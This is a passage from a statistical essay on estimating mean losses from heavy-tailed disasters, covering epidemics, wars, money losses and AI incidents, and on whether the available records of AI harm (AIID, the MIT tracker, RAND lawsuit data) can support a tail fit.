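
(Corral's printed parameters give about 127 million for the last row, but the comparison doesn't depend on the difference.)

With the same ceiling, the two distributions differ by less than a factor of two, and both give a much higher mean than the sample. They also give similar odds that an epidemic with more than a million deaths will kill a billion, about 1% for the log-normal and 1.7% for the generalized Pareto tail. Corral also warns that the risks from a log-normal tail can be enormous. Cirillo and Taleb had conceded in their book chapter that many supposed power laws are really log-normal, but argued that such a wide distribution calls for as much caution as a power law.

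Corral's reanalysis therefore undermines the claim that epidemics follow a power law with an infinite mean, but it supports the warning about sample averages. The two estimates agree only because this log-normal is so wide. A narrower one would have made billion-death epidemics far less likely, and 72 events would still have been a weak basis for choosing between it and the power law.

### Has war declined?

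A shadow mean calculated from past wars applies to future wars only if the process that produces wars stays roughly the same. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that many kinds of violence have declined, including war between great powers since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb wrote their war paper partly to oppose this view.

They tested whether large wars since 1500 follow a homogeneous Poisson process, in which wars start independently of one another at a constant average rate. If so, the gaps between wars should follow an exponential distribution, and periods of equal length should be equally likely to contain a war. The gaps fit that distribution well enough, and they could not reject the hypothesis that equal periods were equally likely to contain a war. Wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that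 average by 114 years, so seventy years without such a war is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

From these results, they conclude in the chapter that there is no trend. But they also graph the number of conflicts per 20 years since 1500, and in the caption they describe it as clearly increasing. They suggest that better records of recent wars may explain the rise. If so, the record is too uneven to show that the true rate has stayed constant.

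Spagat (2017) made a more basic objection in a conference talk, *Pinker versus Taleb*. Cirillo and Taleb assumed a model without a trend, failed to reject it, and took this as proof that there is no trend. They also never compared the periods before and after 1945. Spagat illustrates the problem with the example of a coin that gives 250 heads in its first 500 tosses and 35 in its last 50. A fair coin strays at least this far from an even split over 550 tosses about 40% of the time, so a test of the whole series would not reject fairness. But a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as the one in the last 50 tosses less than 1% of the time, so a test of those tosses alone would reject it. Spagat added that Cirillo and Taleb were refusing to share their data, so other researchers could not compare the two periods themselves.

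Clauset compared how often large wars began before and after 1940, using the 95 wars between states. A war counted as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. Such a war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated many alternative histories, keeping the date of each war but drawing its severity at random from the full record. In these simulations, 62% of the histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

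Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence. If large wars kept starting at the slower post-war rate, it would take about another 100 years before the pattern differed significantly from constant risk. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. Clauset concludes that the risk cannot have changed dramatically, but admits that 95 wars are too few to exclude a smaller change. The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years.

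In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb ran a separate test of the years since 1945. He fitted a straight line to the rescaled severity of successive conflicts, starting with the Second World War, and found that severity fell by about 156,000 deaths per conflict. He then simulated 100,000 sequences that started with the same war, drawing later conflicts at random from a tail distribution that stayed the same. The simulated slopes averaged −28,000 deaths per conflict with a standard deviation of 404,000, so the observed decline was well within the random variation.

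This test could hardly have detected a decline in war deaths, however large. Even if none of the roughly 206 later conflicts had killed anyone, the slope would have been about −32,000 deaths per conflict, almost exactly the simulated average. The test therefore gives no evidence that the risk has stayed the same.

Spagat calls the dispute more or less a "dead heat" if it rests only on the dates and sizes of wars. A test on those data would reject neither constant risk nor a steady decline in risk. Other kinds of evidence might settle the dispute sooner. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker points to shorter military service, less conscription, lower military spending relative to GDP, and the near disappearance of territorial conquest. The evidence on conquest has looked weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

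The timing of conflicts may also be more complicated than either side assumes. Okamoto and colleagues studied 2,369 intervals between successive conflicts involving the same two states from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and minor clashes as well as wars. The intervals follow a power law from about 250 days to 55 years, so very long gaps are more common than they would be if conflicts occurred at a constant rate. Decades of peace between two former enemies, such as France and Germany, are then less surprising and are weaker evidence that the risk has changed.

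Pinker and Taleb agree that the worst possible war could be far deadlier than any in the past. They disagree about whether to express the danger as an average. Pinker thinks no single number can sum up the expected damage of future wars, because war may have become less likely while the worst case has become worse. Cirillo and Taleb answer that the average already includes the worst cases, so anyone unsure about the largest wars must also be unsure whether violence has fallen.

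Separating frequency from severity resolves part of this disagreement. If large wars became half as frequent and the tail stayed the same, expected deaths would halve, so Pinker's evidence matters even if Taleb is right about severity. But uncertainty about severity changes the estimate about as much, since moving ξ from one standard error below its estimate to one above nearly doubles the shadow mean.

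## How much of the estimate comes from the assumed ceiling?

When analysts agree on the tail exponent and cap deaths at the world's population, the usual ways of ending the tail give mean death tolls within a factor of two of each other. The estimates differ much more if disasters tend to stop growing long before they could kill everyone. Proposed ceilings for financial losses differ by a factor of several hundred, which changes the mean about thirteenfold when α = 0.6. No ceiling of this kind can account for the people who would have been born if an extinction had not happened.

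### Other ways to end the tail

Taleb and Cirillo's transformation is one of many that move the ceiling to infinity. Corral objects that nothing about epidemics singles it out, and offers a whole family of alternatives:

z^k = L^k − (H^k − L^k) ln(1 − (y^k − L^k)/(H^k − L^k))

Here y is the death toll, z the dual variable, L the threshold and H the ceiling, as before. Any positive k will do, and k = 1 gives the original transformation. Corral simulated 20 million values from a Pareto tail with α = 0.62, converted them back to deaths with different values of k, and averaged the tolls above 200,000. The mean was 26.5 million deaths for k = 1, 20.7 million for k = 0.5, 11.7 million for k = 0.25 and only 3.9 million for k = 0.1. (The simulation used a pure Pareto tail and not the fitted generalized Pareto tail, whose mean is about 57 million, so these figures are useful only for comparison with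 one another.)

The low end of this range undermines the estimate less than it seems to, because a usable transformation has to leave the recorded events almost unchanged. Otherwise, the exponent fitted to them changes too. At k = 0.1, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become about 2.65 billion on the dual scale. A tail fitted to such values would be heavier and give a mean above 3.9 million. At k = 0.5, the same toll becomes 158 million, which is a tolerable change. A very large k leaves every value below H unchanged and moves the rest to H, which gives a mean of 29.9 million. The transformations that keep the data nearly unchanged therefore give roughly 20 to 30 million. Corral is right that the choice among them is arbitrary, but it moves the estimate by less than a quarter in either direction.

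### Where the excess probability goes

An unbounded Pareto tail gives some probability to death tolls larger than H, and any model with a ceiling has to move that probability below H. Hard truncation spreads it over the whole range, while Taleb and Cirillo's transformation puts nearly all of it just below H, where the density grows without limit, roughly like 1/(H − y). Corral calls this "unphysical", since there is no reason to think epidemics that kill essentially everyone are so likely. It is also hard to reconcile with extreme value theory, in which a density that rises this fast at its endpoint corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of minus infinity, the opposite extreme from a heavy tail.

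The peak is clear in the invented record of 20 incidents (α = 0.6, L = 10 deaths, H = 8.3 billion). Under the transformation, one exceedance in about 560,000 kills more than 99% of humanity, and such events account for 18% of the shadow mean. Under hard truncation, only one in 37 million is that deadly, and they account for 0.4% of the mean.

The table compares Corral's conditional means for epidemics with the same calculations for the invented record. "Taper at H" means that the power-law density is multiplied by e^(−x/H), so around H it starts to drop noticeably faster than the power law but does not fall straight to zero.

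| Treatment of the ceiling | Epidemics above 200,000 deaths | Invented record, above 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All excess probability placed at H | 29.9 million | 92,000 |
| Taleb and Cirillo's transformation | 26.5 million | 82,000 |
| Hard truncation at H | 18.3 million | 55,000 |
| Taper at H | 16.3 million | 49,000 |
| Taper at H/10 | 6.6 million | 20,000 |
| Taper at H/100 | 2.7 million | 8,000 |
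| Sample mean | 14.0 million | 260 (typical) |

The figure of 92,000 is also an upper limit on the mean for any tail that stays on or below the fitted power law and ends at H, because the mean is the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities. There is no comparable lower limit. If the tail ended at a million deaths, the mean would be about 1,500. A record of 20 incidents could hardly rule this out, because 98% of such records would contain nothing above a million deaths even if the tail extended to H.

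Truncation gives the lower mean, contrary to what Taleb and Cirillo expected, and the gap widens as the tail gets heavier. For a distant ceiling and α below 1, the ratio of their mean to the truncated one is close to

Γ(2 − α)/α

which is greater than 1 for every α between 0 and 1. It is 1.06 at α = 0.9, 1.48 at α = 0.6 and 3.0 at α = 0.3. Their expectation does hold for the model that places all the excess probability at H, whose mean is higher than theirs by up to 13%. They list that model and truncation as separate methods in this paper, but in their study of banks "hard truncation" means placing the excess at H. They may have mixed up the two.

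### Could the data decide?

Corral's more serious objection is that we could not tell from any realistic record which of these tails is right. For epidemics, the plain, truncated and transformed power laws nearly coincide up to about a billion deaths. Corral puts the chance that at least one of 72 epidemics exceeds that level at about 1%. A taper at H/2 diverges from the other curves at a slightly lower death toll, but the chance of an event in the range where it differs is still only about 5%.

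The 1% is too low because Corral extends the power law with α = 0.62 down to 1,000 deaths. That would put fewer than three of the 72 epidemics above 200,000 deaths, but the actual list has 25. With the generalized Pareto tail that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to those 25, the chance of an epidemic with more than a billion deaths is about 25%. The higher chance doesn't solve the problem with the estimate, because several of the candidate tails allow such an event, and a single occurrence would not show which tail is correct.

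The epidemic data do count against the lowest taper in the table. With H at 8 billion, a taper at H/100 begins at about 80 million deaths, well below the toll of the Black Death. If the exponent stays at 0.62, a set of 25 large epidemics would include one as deadly as the Black Death less than 2% of the time, compared with 36% for the plain power law. So for epidemics, the plausible estimates span a narrower range than the full table.

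An AI record whose worst incident killed 2,800 people can't be used to check the assumed ceiling. Even if the tail had no ceiling, only about one in 11,000 records of 20 incidents each would include an incident with more deaths than there are people. Albrecher and Beirlant describe a formal test that starts from an unbounded Pareto tail and looks for a bend among the largest values, but it would find no bend in such a record.

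Insurers sometimes have enough data to see the tail taper. Albrecher and Beirlant fit a tapered power law to the largest 4,920 claims in a set of Norwegian fire insurance data, and the biggest of these fall visibly below a pure power law. They suggest that one reason insurance tails may taper is that insurers inspect the biggest claims more closely. AI losses could also taper if people intervene more forcefully as damage grows, but no one could estimate that effect until the record included incidents large enough to provoke such a response.

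Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that risk analysts should use other measures. Quantiles up to the 99.9% level would qualify, since the ceiling hardly affects them. But an insurer or regulator setting aside money for average losses needs to know about the mean, and if α is known, the model with all the excess at H still gives a firm upper limit on it. Corral's advice is more convincing for someone who wants a single best estimate.

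### Why the whole population may be the wrong ceiling

A death toll cannot exceed the population, but it may not be able to come anywhere near it either. Physicists have a standard way to study this, called finite-size scaling, which describes how the size of a system limits the size of the events inside it. Corral proposes it as the proper framework for epidemics and writes the density as

f(x) = (1/L) (L/x)^(1+α) G(x/S^d)

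S is the spatial extent of the system, such as the width of a region. G is an unknown function that stays constant for small events and falls quickly once x is larger than about S^d. The exponent d determines how fast the largest possible events grow as the system grows. When α is below 1, the mean is proportional to L^α S^(d(1 − α)), so its scaling depends on both d and α. The formula does not include the population.

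Assuming that the population is the ceiling amounts to assuming that the largest events fill the whole system. Corral gives two textbook models in which they don't. One is the simple model of contagion with R = 1, where each case leads to one new case on average and the outbreak spreads through a tree of contacts. The largest outbreaks grow with the square of the tree's depth, while the number of people in the tree grows exponentially. If each person has two contacts further down, a tree 32 generations deep holds 8.6 billion people, but the outbreaks die out at a scale of about 32², or roughly a thousand cases. (The theory leaves out a constant factor, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

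The other model is percolation on a square grid, where clusters form among randomly occupied sites. In this model d is 1.896, slightly below the value of 2 for a cluster that fills the grid. On a grid with 8.3 billion sites, the cut-off would be around 30% of the total, again up to a constant factor. So the effective ceiling could be a large share of the population or less than a millionth of it, depending on how the harm spreads.

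In principle, d can be measured by comparing isolated regions with different populations to see how the average toll grows with population, as Corral (2020) suggested in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*. The data on epidemics are too scarce for this, and the later paper adds that the comparison would ideally use the location of every death. For AI incidents, it isn't clear what the system would be. It could be the users of one model, or all the machines that share a flaw. A fault in driverless cars can only kill people in or near the cars. An AI system that set out to kill people would not be limited to those nearby, so for that scenario the world's population may be the right ceiling after all.

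Someone who believes in a lower effective ceiling can still use the shadow mean formula. Because of the factor e^(−w/H) in its integral, the shadow mean is also what a tapered tail would give if the taper set in at the scale of the whole population. Replacing H with a smaller number moves the taper down. At α = 0.6, an effective ceiling a hundred times lower divides the mean by 6.3, which turns 82,000 deaths into 13,000. (The table has 8,000 for a taper at H/100 because Corral applies the factor to the density and not to the exceedance probability.)

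### A ceiling for losses in money

Deaths cannot exceed the world population, which is easy to look up, but losses in money have no such natural limit. Cirillo and Taleb used the 2020 population of 7.7 billion for every epidemic in their list, including ancient ones, and argued that this was safe. Updating the figure to 8.3 billion raises the mean by only 3% at α = 0.6.

The cost of a disaster can exceed one year's world GDP, which is the obvious candidate for the ceiling. GDP is a flow, the value of what the world produces in a year, but a disaster can destroy buildings and machines that took decades to accumulate and reduce output for many years afterwards. Taleb and Cirillo suggest GDP as a limit on a company's sales, which are also a flow. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world GDP at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, at market exchange rates.

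World wealth is a stock, so it is a better match for destroyed property. It equals roughly four years of output. But wealth leaves out most of what people would have earned in the future. To include those earnings, economists add up all future output and discount the later years. If output is now Y, grows at a rate g and is discounted at a rate r, the total is Y/(r − g). The IMF projects growth of 2.4% for 2031 at market exchange rates. If that continued forever, all future output would be worth about 38 times this year's at a discount rate of 5%, and 167 times at 3%. At a discount rate of 2.4% or below, the sum is infinite, so there is no ceiling.

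Another possibility is to put a price on lives. At $10 million a death, the deaths of all 8.3 billion people would count as a loss of $83,000 trillion, or about 660 times world output. The value per life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying values their own life at $10 million. The total is far larger than all the wealth in the world because it measures how bad the loss would be, not what anyone could spend.

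The table shows what these ceilings do to an invented record of money losses with a threshold of $10 million and α = 0.6.

| Ceiling | Amount | Multiple of 2026 output | Shadow mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of world output | $126 trillion | 1 | $15 billion |
| World wealth, assumed to be four years of output | $505 trillion | 4 | $27 billion |
| All future output, discounted at 5% | $4,900 trillion | 38 | $66 billion |
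| All future output, discounted at 3% | $21,000 trillion | 167 | $119 billion |
| Everyone alive, at $10 million a death | $83,000 trillion | 657 | $206 billion |

The recorded losses, the exponent and the threshold are the same in every row, yet the mean in the last row is 13 times the mean in the first. The effect of the ceiling is larger when the tail is heavier. The same change of ceiling multiplies the mean by about 4 at α = 0.8 and by more than 90 at α = 0.3. An analyst who is unsure of α is therefore also unsure how much the ceiling matters.

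In their study of banks, Cirillo and Taleb report that changing the ceiling H within the same order of magnitude does not alter their conclusions. That is a fair claim for a bank, whose stock market value is available every day. For society as a whole, the candidate ceilings span almost three orders of magnitude, and the choice between them is partly a moral one.

Smaller choices about the ceiling also affect the estimate. The IMF puts world output in 2026 at $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries. Basing the ceiling on that figure would raise the mean by a quarter. The IMF also expects output at market exchange rates to reach $158.4 trillion in 2031, and updating the ceiling to match would add about 9% to the mean even if AI became no more dangerous.

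A single company's ceiling can also rise without anyone noticing. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of reinsurers, the firms that insure insurance companies. Each contract a reinsurer sells has a maximum payout, but the reinsurer may hold many contracts on the same source of risk, and its maximum loss is then the sum of those payouts. An insurer that covers hundreds of businesses using the same AI model is in a similar position, because one flaw in the model could trigger every policy.

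### The dismal theorem

Economists met a similar problem when studying climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published the dismal theorem. As Cirillo and Taleb summarize it, standard economic analysis fails for extremely heavy-tailed risks because the expected loss can be so large that the usual actuarial calculations are useless. They respond that no loss is infinite, so a ceiling restores a finite mean.

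A ceiling on losses only partly answers Weitzman's point. His theorem concerns consumption, meaning what people have to live on. Consumption cannot fall below zero, so the loss is already capped at 100%. The theorem still gives an infinite result because an extra dollar is worth more to people who have almost nothing, and in the standard models its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

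A common assumption in such models is that a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable. If each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely, each one adds ten times as much to the expected value of that dollar as the one before, and the sum has no limit. People in this model would give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst case.

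The usual remedy is to assume that consumption cannot fall below some minimum, or to cap the value of an extra dollar. Weitzman considered a minimum derived from the value of a statistical life, the same kind of figure as the $10 million above. Either remedy makes the answer finite but dependent on where the limit is set. In the example, lowering the minimum from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% makes the result about ten times larger, whereas raising H tenfold at α = 0.6 multiplies the shadow mean by only 2.5. So a ceiling that works tolerably well for deaths or dollars can leave an estimate of lost welfare almost entirely dependent on an assumption about the worst case.

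### People who are not yet born

Everything so far counts only losses to people alive today, or to an economy that carries on in some form. Many of those who worry about extinction are more concerned about the generations that would never exist. Nobody knows how many people that would be, so H has no known value. Guessing a very large number wouldn't solve the problem either, because the loss of future lives isn't proportional to present deaths. If a disaster killed 90% of humanity and the survivors recovered, few future lives might be lost in the long run, whereas all of them would be lost if everybody died. The loss therefore jumps at the ceiling, and a power law fitted to incidents with a few dozen deaths contains no information about the size of the jump.

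The shape of the tail near H made only a modest difference to the average death toll, but it has a decisive effect on the estimated chance of extinction, defined roughly here as fewer than 5,000 survivors. In the invented record, Taleb and Cirillo's transformation implies that one exceedance in 1.1 million is that deadly. Hard truncation implies one in 620 billion, and placing all the excess probability at H implies one in 225,000.

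If a trillion people would otherwise be born in the future, the expected number of future lives lost per exceedance is about 900,000 under the transformation, fewer than two under hard truncation, and 4.5 million with the excess at H. All three tails fit the 20 recorded incidents equally well.

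## What records of AI harm exist, and can a tail be fitted to them?

Nobody can yet fit a credible tail to the public records of AI harm. The main obstacle is the severity data rather than the number of incidents. The best-known database holds about 1,600 incidents, far more than the 72 epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb used, but researchers mostly describe severity with ratings such as "minor" or "severe", which aren't enough to estimate a tail exponent. Few incidents have a well-documented death toll or cost, and those few have too little in common to belong in one distribution.

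### Who keeps the records

Most research on AI harm starts from the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose founders took the idea from aviation safety databases. Editors collect its incidents by hand from news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studies 962 of these incidents and 4,743 related reports. It accepts the common criticism that press coverage is a poor guide to why a system failed, and instead uses the reports to study how developers, victims and lawmakers respond.

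The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the same incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the procedure. A language model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms. It then rates each harm in a second request that leaves out the original reports, because their commentary had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tracker now reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to its page *How is AI harming us?*

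*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a June 2026 export of the tracker, which had 1,498 incidents. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. Each kind has three ratings (direct, indirect and inferred from the description), which makes 30 per incident. The largest group, with 567 incidents, involves malicious actors, while 314 incidents involve failures or limitations of the AI system.

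The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident Overview* reports that about half of the incidents were intentional and that the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. A tail fitted to the whole list would therefore mix frauds with accidents, but extreme value theory assumes that the observations come from one distribution.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also draws on media accounts. A third collection, AIAAIC, covers controversies as well as incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the three define an incident differently. According to Globaia's summary of the OECD's definitions, a hazard could plausibly lead to harm, while an incident has caused it. A serious incident becomes a disaster when it tests or exceeds a community's capacity to cope.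 The same number of deaths could therefore be a disaster in a village but not in a large city.

Lawsuits are another possible source. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a report on the insurability of AI by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. They examined 713 generative AI incidents from the AIID and 249 lawsuits from a litigation database. Misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents, but 150 of the lawsuits are about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Sums from lawsuits can't fill in the missing severities of the incidents, because the harms in the news are mostly not the ones in court.

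The tracker and the RAND report both draw on the AIID, so adding their counts together would mostly count the same incidents again.

### Why ratings do not determine an exponent

A rating puts incidents in order of severity but doesn't show how far apart they are, and the tail exponent depends on those distances. If severities follow a Pareto tail with exponent α, squaring them all changes the exponent to α/2, but the incidents stay in the same order and could keep the same ratings. Raising the severities to any positive power c divides the exponent by c, so the same ratings are compatible with any positive exponent.

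Giudici and colleagues warn that numbering the severity levels doesn't by itself justify treating the steps between them as equal, and nothing suggests that an incident rated 5 is five times as harmful as one rated 1.

Ratings would be more useful if each level began at a known amount. If N₂ incidents have a rating of 2 or higher and N₅ have a rating of 5, a Pareto tail implies

α = ln(N₂/N₅) / ln(B₅/B₂)

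where B₂ and B₅ are the losses at which levels 2 and 5 begin. In the June 2026 export, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm and 10 have a rating of 5. At most 332 therefore have a rating of 2 or higher. (Some may have a rating of 0, which would lower the exponents below.) The table shows what these counts imply for different boundaries.

| Loss at which level 5 begins | Implied α |
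|---|---|
| 10 times the start of level 2 | 1.52 |
| 100 times | 0.76 |
| 1,000 times | 0.51 |
| 10,000 times | 0.38 |
| 1 million times | 0.25 |

Without a ceiling, the mean would be infinite in every row except the first, even though all the rows use the same ratings.

The levels run from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), and the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* describes them as having quantifiable criteria. Knowing the boundaries in dollars would show which row applies, but the estimate would still depend heavily on the ten incidents rated 5. If the loss at which level 5 begins is a thousand times the loss at which level 2 begins, halving the number of incidents rated 5 raises α from 0.51 to 0.61, and doubling it lowers α to 0.41. With a threshold of $10 million and a ceiling of one year's world output, the shadow mean is more than fifteen times as large at an α of 0.41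 as at 0.61. Judging by Mylius's spot checks, rating errors of this size are quite possible. With only four boundaries above level 1, an analyst could also hardly tell a power law from a log-normal.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to fitting a tail, but it uses language models' wrong answers rather than incidents. Wang asked 21 models 10,000 questions each. Other models scored the severity of the errors from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, and three human experts scored a sample. Wang then estimated b, the slope seismologists use to describe how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. A lower b means severe errors are more common relative to minor ones.

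Seismologists can turn this slope into a power law for energy because they know that each step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Nobody has measured how much more harm each extra point on Wang's scale represents. If each point means ten times as much harm, α equals b, and the slopes from the human scores (0.72 to 1.27) fall on both sides of 1. If each point means a hundred times as much, α is half of b and falls below 1 for every model.

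Wang acknowledges that claims about the far tail "are not available" on a scale with a fixed top. The results also depended on having nine levels. When Wang merged them into five, the number the tracker has above zero, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

One of Wang's tests does on a small scale the kind of extrapolation that a shadow mean requires. Wang fitted the slope to errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. So a tail fitted under mild conditions may have the right shape and still underestimate the number of severe events in harsher ones.

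### Fatal crashes with low ratings

The ratings can also measure something other than the harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, nearly all of the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents are rated "negligible" or "minor" and none is rated "severe", even though known fatal crashes include a 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The ratings come from a field meant to capture national security impact, which the paper describes as a poor substitute for physical harm.

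The three incidents rated "substantial" are a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver assistance, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. The Tesla allegations, which concern marketing, are rated higher than two deaths.

To calculate a trend, the study converted the four levels into scores of 1, 3, 10 and 50, which total 180 for the 75 incidents. Correcting the two fatal crashes to "severe" would raise the total by about half, to about 275, though the size of the increase depends on the choice of 50 as the top score.

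An older scale, *CSETv0* in the AI Incident Database, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classes harm as "severe" both when a small number of people died and when they almost did. CSET's annotators classified 100 incidents of all levels of severity, of which 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Near misses are useful for preventing accidents, but they can't be used to fit a distribution of deaths because nobody died in them.

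The annotators also recorded whether anyone had died, which was true of eight incidents, but this yes-or-no field doesn't give the number of deaths. They entered a financial cost only if a source reported one.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Number of People Affected* also shows incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people suffered harm or faced a risk. These figures don't count deaths separately, so a deepfake that more than a million people watched would fall into the same band as a poisoning that killed more than a million.

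### What counts as AI, and as one event?

The tracker's export covers "AI, algorithmic, or automated systems". One of its first entries, rated 4 for direct physical harm, lists airplane passengers and crew as the victims in 2018. This is the Boeing 737 MAX crash off Indonesia that October, which killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic control system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Many engineers would not call that system AI, because it followed a fixed rule and was not trained on data. Using their definition would remove the crash and its 189 deaths from the record.

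CSET later adopted a stricter test, under which someone must have suffered harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* list 28 incidents in transportation and storage, of which 21 pass this test. Draft guidance from the European Commission would also count harm that an AI system causes indirectly, such as when its incorrect medical analysis leads a doctor to harm a patient.

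Human supervision makes attribution harder still. The public-health study includes Tesla crashes among its 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents. When the researchers tried interpreting the record as experts would, they removed every Tesla incident because a human was supposed to be supervising the car. Including these crashes and excluding them are both defensible choices.

The number and size of events in a record also depend on how an analyst separates them. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after the same control system malfunctioned, killing 157 people. An analyst could count each flight as an event, with 189 and 157 deaths, or count the shared design flaw as one event with 346 deaths.

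The choice matters even more when each accident is small. Suppose that a flaw in a driver-assistance system causes 50 crashes with one death each. With a threshold of 10 deaths, an analyst who counts the crashes separately excludes them all from the tail, but one who groups them includes a single event with 50 deaths. War researchers face the same choice when they decide whether a series of campaigns is one war.

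AI could make such clusters common. One way that AI losses can pile up, according to the RAND report, is that many companies depend on the same underlying model, as Hinton explains. A failure in that model would reach all of its customers. The report also warns of a "legal shock", in which a court ruling makes a widespread practice grounds for claims against many companies at once. A regulator might count the ruling as one event, while the companies' insurers would receive hundreds of separate claims.

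### A trial fit

The table lists fatal incidents with a documented death toll. It is incomplete, because accident reports and court files contain other deaths, but it shows the kind of data available for fitting a tail.

| Incident | Deaths | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, Indonesia, 2018 | 189 | The control system may not count as AI |
| Boeing 737 MAX, Ethiopia, 2019 | 157 | Same flaw, so arguably the same event |
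| Tesla on Autopilot, 2016 | 1 | A human driver was supposed to supervise |
| Uber test car, 2018 | 1 | A safety driver was in the car |
| Industrial robot that mistook a worker for an object | 1 | The robot may not count as AI |

(The last case is one of the more severe entries in the tracker, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025).)

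Only the two plane crashes exceed a threshold of 10 deaths. The formula for α̂ gives 0.35 if we count them as two events and 0.28 if we count them as one, but neither figure is a meaningful estimate. The first has a standard error of about 0.25. More importantly, both crashes resulted from the same flaw in one aircraft model, so they provide no information about how severity varies across AI systems.

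Lowering the threshold to one death would bring in many more incidents, but the estimate would then depend mainly on how thoroughly someone had searched for single deaths. The whole-number version of the estimator gives about 0.4 for the five incidents in the table. Adding 15 incidents with one death each would raise it to about 1.1, high enough to make the mean finite even without a ceiling.

Dollar figures are no easier to use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions an AI-assisted scam that cost $25.6 million. The AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay far more, $1.5 billion, to settle claims over pirated books.

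| Case | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted scam | $25.6 million | Money that criminals took from the victim |
| Anthropic's settlement over pirated books | $1.5 billion | What the company paid to end a lawsuit |

The settlement measures liability rather than harm. It pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, much more than an author earns from the sale of a single copy. US copyright law normally allows damages of at least $750 per work, whatever the author lost, so a company that copied hundreds of thousands of books could have owed very large damages. Harm can also create no liability, as when nobody sues over a death or the victim's family loses in court.

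The settlement may not belong in a record of AI incidents, because the claims concerned how Anthropic obtained the books, not what its models did. It could also be counted by book, as half a million losses of $3,000, each far below any threshold for a catastrophe. With a threshold of $10 million, the formula gives 1.06 for the scam alone and 0.34 when the settlement is added as one event. Neither number is usable, but a single questionable entry could have a similar effect on an estimate from a somewhat longer list.

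So neither list contains ten incidents that share a unit and a workable definition. The list of deaths has too few separate events above the threshold from systems that most people would call AI, and the financial losses lack a common measure. Converting deaths into dollars would combine the lists, but the assumed value of a life would then shape the tail. At $10 million a death, the plane crashes would become losses of about $1.9 billion and $1.6 billion.

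Nobody seems to have published a tail fitted to AI incidents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, is one of the nearest attempts. It sorts incidents from a public database of cybersecurity breaches by type of loss, but does not use them to estimate real claim rates for AI agents. It uses costs from related fields, from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems, only to check that its assumed severities are plausible.

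*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) includes a heavy tail in its example of a warehouse robot. The model starts from data on ordinary machinery and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, with a severity drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts can choose ε and the shape parameter ξ, then revise them as data come in. This is a sensible way to set up a scenario, but the tail is based on expert judgment rather than a record of AI failures.

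### Would mandatory reporting help?

California law requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. When *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these collision reports with the AIID, the monthly counts were almost unrelated (r = 0.123). Allowing for a delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, reported collisions fell almost to zero, but the number of incidents in the AIID rose because the company was in the news.

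Mandatory reports are therefore much better evidence of how often vehicles crash, and the mileage lets us calculate a crash rate. They are less useful for estimating the tail, because a car crash seldom kills more than a few people. Even thousands of reports would include almost no crashes with more than 10 deaths.

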